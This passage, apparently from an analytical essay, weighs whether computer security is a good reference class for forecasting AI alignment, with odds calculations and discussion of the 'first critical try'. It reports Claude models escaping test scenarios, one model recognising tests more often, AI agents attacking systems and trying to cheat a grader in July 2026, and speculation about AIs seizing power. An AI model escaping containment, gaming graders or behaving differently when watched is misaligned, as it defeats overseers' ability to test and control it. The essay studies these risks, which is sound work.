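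| Model | Scenarios in which it escaped |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessors, so the tendency to break out did not rise with the ability to do so. This supports Belrose and Pope's view that developers can train away a fault once they know about it, and it counts against the idea that stronger models will inevitably attack more. But 3.1% is more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests. Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

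The figures also don't cover Anthropic's most advanced model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company already uses a newer one internally. The July attacks don't show how a much stronger system would behave, either. The agents at Hugging Face set off their own alarms by mistake, crashed some of their own machines, and never discovered that the grader they feared did not exist. A more capable agent trying to cheat would probably make fewer such mistakes and leave investigators less evidence.

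## How each difference changes a forecast based on security

A large enough difference between security and alignment is a reason to start the forecast from a different record instead of adjusting an estimate based on security's. For smaller differences, adjusting the estimate once for each can still be misleading, because adjustments that look separate can depend on one another.

### The outside view

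Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) describes two ways to predict when a building will be finished. A planner using the "internal approach" considers what might delay this particular building, such as strikes, late deliveries or bad weather. Each delay is unlikely, so the planner expects to finish on time. But if there are ten possible delays, each independent and with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The "external approach", which forecasters now call the outside view, starts from how long similar projects usually take.

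Kahneman and Tversky's full procedure uses both kinds of information:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here ρ measures how well such guesses predict outcomes, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Suppose a publisher guesses that a novel will sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. Given two manuscripts, the publisher correctly picks the better seller 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so Kahneman and Tversky use 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 as a rough value for ρ. The estimate is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

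Nobody can work out ρ this way for forecasts about aligning very capable AI, because none of the outcomes is known yet. A cautious forecaster would pick a low ρ and stay close to the class average, so the forecast would depend mostly on the choice of class. Kahneman and Tversky also accept that some problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting when someone will find a cure for leukaemia. These problems have little or no relevant record, so an expert has to rely on the details.

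### One case, many classes

A new novel belongs to the classes of books by the same author, books on the same topic, and all hardback novels. The largest class gives the best statistics but includes the least similar books. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that the probability of an event can change depending on how someone classifies it. He argues that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, though many people think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling 20% a personal judgement.

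This lets people choose the class that gives the answer they want, a habit forecasters call "reference class tennis". The security professional in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* puts hard AI projects in the same class as secure operating systems, and says such a project is "totally, irretrievably doomed" unless someone with the full security mindset leads it from the start. A forum post, *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, uses software in general as its class, and software very rarely works on its first test.

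Pope thinks the difficulty of ordinary machine learning research is a better guide. In his objections to Yudkowsky, he discusses generative adversarial networks, a method for teaching AI to generate images. Yudkowsky had assumed the method couldn't have worked on the first try, but its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said it did, with less than a day's work. This corrects Yudkowsky's example, but one case is weak evidence of how often new methods work the first time. Famous security breaches are also weak evidence of how often systems fail, because nobody reports the years in which a system wasn't breached.

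Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities. Security has many cases, but people disagree about how similar they are to alignment, so the comparison may be only an analogy. Kokotajlo also complains that people now use "outside view" for many other methods, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and dismissing a claim because it sounds weird. He likes some of these methods but objects to giving them the same credibility as reference classes.

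Trends can mislead too. In his talk on adversarial machine learning, Carlini said that someone extrapolating from the trend up to 2020 would have expected the best defence for image networks to reach about 90% accuracy under attack by 2024, well above what researchers achieved.

Forecasters can make reference class tennis harder by choosing a class before they look up its success rate, or by publishing forecasts based on several classes.

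### Differences that change the class

If alignment has no adversary, the closest comparison is reliability engineering, which has a mixed record. The moon landing succeeded on the first try. But a commenter under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) says the Mars Observer spacecraft failed after vapour built up for 11 months, undetected by any sensor. Another says at least two people had described in classified reports the conditions under which a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode, and one later exploded under those conditions. Officials thought the technical fix too expensive, so they used manuals to instruct operators to avoid those conditions, but the control room didn't display the number operators needed to do so.

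If the most important difference is that nobody can write down the target, spam filtering is a closer match. Nobody has an exact definition of junk mail, so filters learn from messages that people have marked. Everyday experience suggests that these filters keep email usable but never catch everything. Adversarial machine learning is also close, although its researchers could state their objective exactly. Its record is poor, by Carlini's account. A forecaster who focuses on this difference could therefore rely on either a fairly encouraging record or a very discouraging one.

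A served model resembles a web service because its operator can update it centrally. Operators of web services can often undo a bad change quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but attackers still break into websites.

There may be no reference class for an opponent stronger than everyone defending against it. Every attacker on record in computer security was a person or a tool that people had built, and the AI agents of 2026 were not far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo gives "I don't think there are any good reference classes" as an example of a reasonable claim about human-level AI, provided the speaker then uses another method.

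A forecaster who changes the reference class because of a difference must not also adjust the estimate for that difference. Suppose someone moves from security to reliability engineering because training has no adversary. Most reliability cases had no adversary either, so raising the estimate again for that reason would count the difference twice.

### A worked example with odds

The following numbers are invented to show how adjustments combine. They are expressed as odds because a forecaster can adjust odds by multiplying. A 20% chance of success means one success for every four failures, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3 / (3 + 4), or about 43%.

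| Difference | Heading with the evidence | Factor | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (security's record) | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Missing specification | What can be specified and proved in software and in AI | 1/2 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Opacity | Reading source code and reading a trained network | 1/2 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Retraining | Experiments on correcting a model by retraining and steering | 3 | 3 to 16 | 16% |
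| Absent adversary | Arguments over whether alignment faces an adversary | 4 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Superhuman opponent | How a stronger search for flaws changes the odds | 1/10 | 3 to 40 | 7% |

The last row is wrong, because it counts an absent adversary and a superhuman opponent at the same time. If the opponent exists, the factor of 4 has to go. The factor of 3 for retraining probably has to go too, because developers can train away only the faults they notice, and such an opponent could hide its faults. The correct calculation is then

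1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/160

Odds of 1 to 160 equal a probability of about 0.6%, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. If retraining kept half its value, the factor would be 1.5 and the probability would still be only 0.9%.

The general rule comes from probability theory. For two differences A and B, the factors are

factor for A = P(A | success) / P(A | failure)

factor for B = P(B | success and A) / P(B | failure and A)

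P(A | success) is the probability of finding A in a case that succeeds. The second line shows that the factor for B must take A into account. For example, a hospital patient may be young and able to climb stairs. Each fact improves her chance of going home early, but most young patients can climb stairs, so once the doctors know she is young, learning that she can climb stairs adds little.

A missing specification and opacity both leave developers unsure whether a model does what they want, so their factors may overlap in this way. If the overlap were complete, one factor of 1/2 would cover both, and the 43% would become 60%. The factors for retraining and the absent adversary may also overlap. If retraining helps partly by stopping an opponent from developing, a forecaster who uses both factors in full counts that benefit twice.

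A forecaster also has to allow for not knowing whether the opponent will appear. If q is the probability that it does, then

P(success) = (1 − q) × 43% + q × 0.6%

The chance of success is about 39% if q is 10% and about 22% if q is 50%. The second figure is close to the 20% from security's record only by coincidence, because it averages two very different situations, in one of which developers almost always fail. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about q, so they could accept every factor in the table and still make very different forecasts.

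None of the four factors behind the 43% comes from counting cases, because nobody has a list of software projects in which the defender could retrain the attacker. If all four were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result could be as low as 4% or as high as 92%. Even that range may be too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%.

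### What counts as success

The classes also differ in what they count as success:

| Class | What usually counts as success |
|---|---|
| Computer security | Losses stay small enough for the organisation to carry on |
| Reliability engineering | Failures are rare enough for the intended use |
| Spam filtering | Most junk is stopped and little real mail is lost |
| Adversarial machine learning | The network stays accurate under attack |
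| Web services | Faults are short and the operator can restore the service |
| Alignment of very capable AI | No failure is so bad that it prevents another attempt |

*Security Mindset* is by a practitioner who had worked for a few organisations that treated a breach as a threat to their existence, but who privately thought of the retailer TJX. TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. Customers and other victims often bear much of the cost of a breach, so a company can survive one more easily than it deserves to.

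Security's record looks much worse if the standard is whether a program could go a year without a payout when someone offers a million dollars for finding flaws in it. The practitioner guesses that only a few substantial programs could.

The choice of standard for success can affect the forecast more than all the differences together. Suppose that over ten years attackers break into 90 of 100 companies, and that 5 of the 100 go out of business as a result. The starting odds of success are 1 to 9 if success means keeping every attacker out, but 19 to 1, or 171 times as high, if it means staying in business. Every factor in the worked example is far smaller than that.

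People who cite security as a warning about AI normally use the strict standard. That makes sense if a single failure could be fatal, but much less sense if the failure is a chatbot sometimes being rude.

### Whether there will be a second attempt

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that developers will have to align a dangerously capable AI on "the first critical try". His concern is that simple, reliable methods often take a long time to find, not that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated kind of unit that made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers later found that a much simpler unit works better. Yudkowsky expects developers to make the critical attempt with alignment methods equivalent to the older units.

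Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the “first critical try” to the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He thinks people can perhaps prevent any single AI from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. It would be harder to prevent a group of AIs from reaching it, because people may need some powerful AIs to guard against others. The AIs might not have to cooperate, since a war, for example, could give many of them a reason to seize power at about the same time.

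Having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely. Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because it almost certainly isn't. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2026 post adds that each side in a war may get only one chance, yet one side often wins. So the lack of a second attempt raises the standard a forecaster should use, but the probability of meeting it still depends on how well developers can prepare.

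Optimists expect to prepare by learning from small, early failures. Sam Marks, quoted by another commenter, argues that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* similarly argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can catch and correct misaligned models, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

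Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied that developers would learn something, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. One defender compares the optimists to someone who is asked whether the month's paintings will cover the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money. Developers may learn a lot from weak systems and still miss a problem that first appears in a system strong enough to defeat them.

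Another commenter suggests comparing how fast a system goes wrong with how fast people can notice and correct it. Early failures help if people can keep up. The attacks of July 2026 were early failures of the kind optimists expect, and developers could try again afterward. But OpenAI's first repair held for only about a day, and Anthropic took months to discover its own earliest break-ins. Developers would have to notice and correct failures much faster than that if a later system could do irreversible damage within hours.
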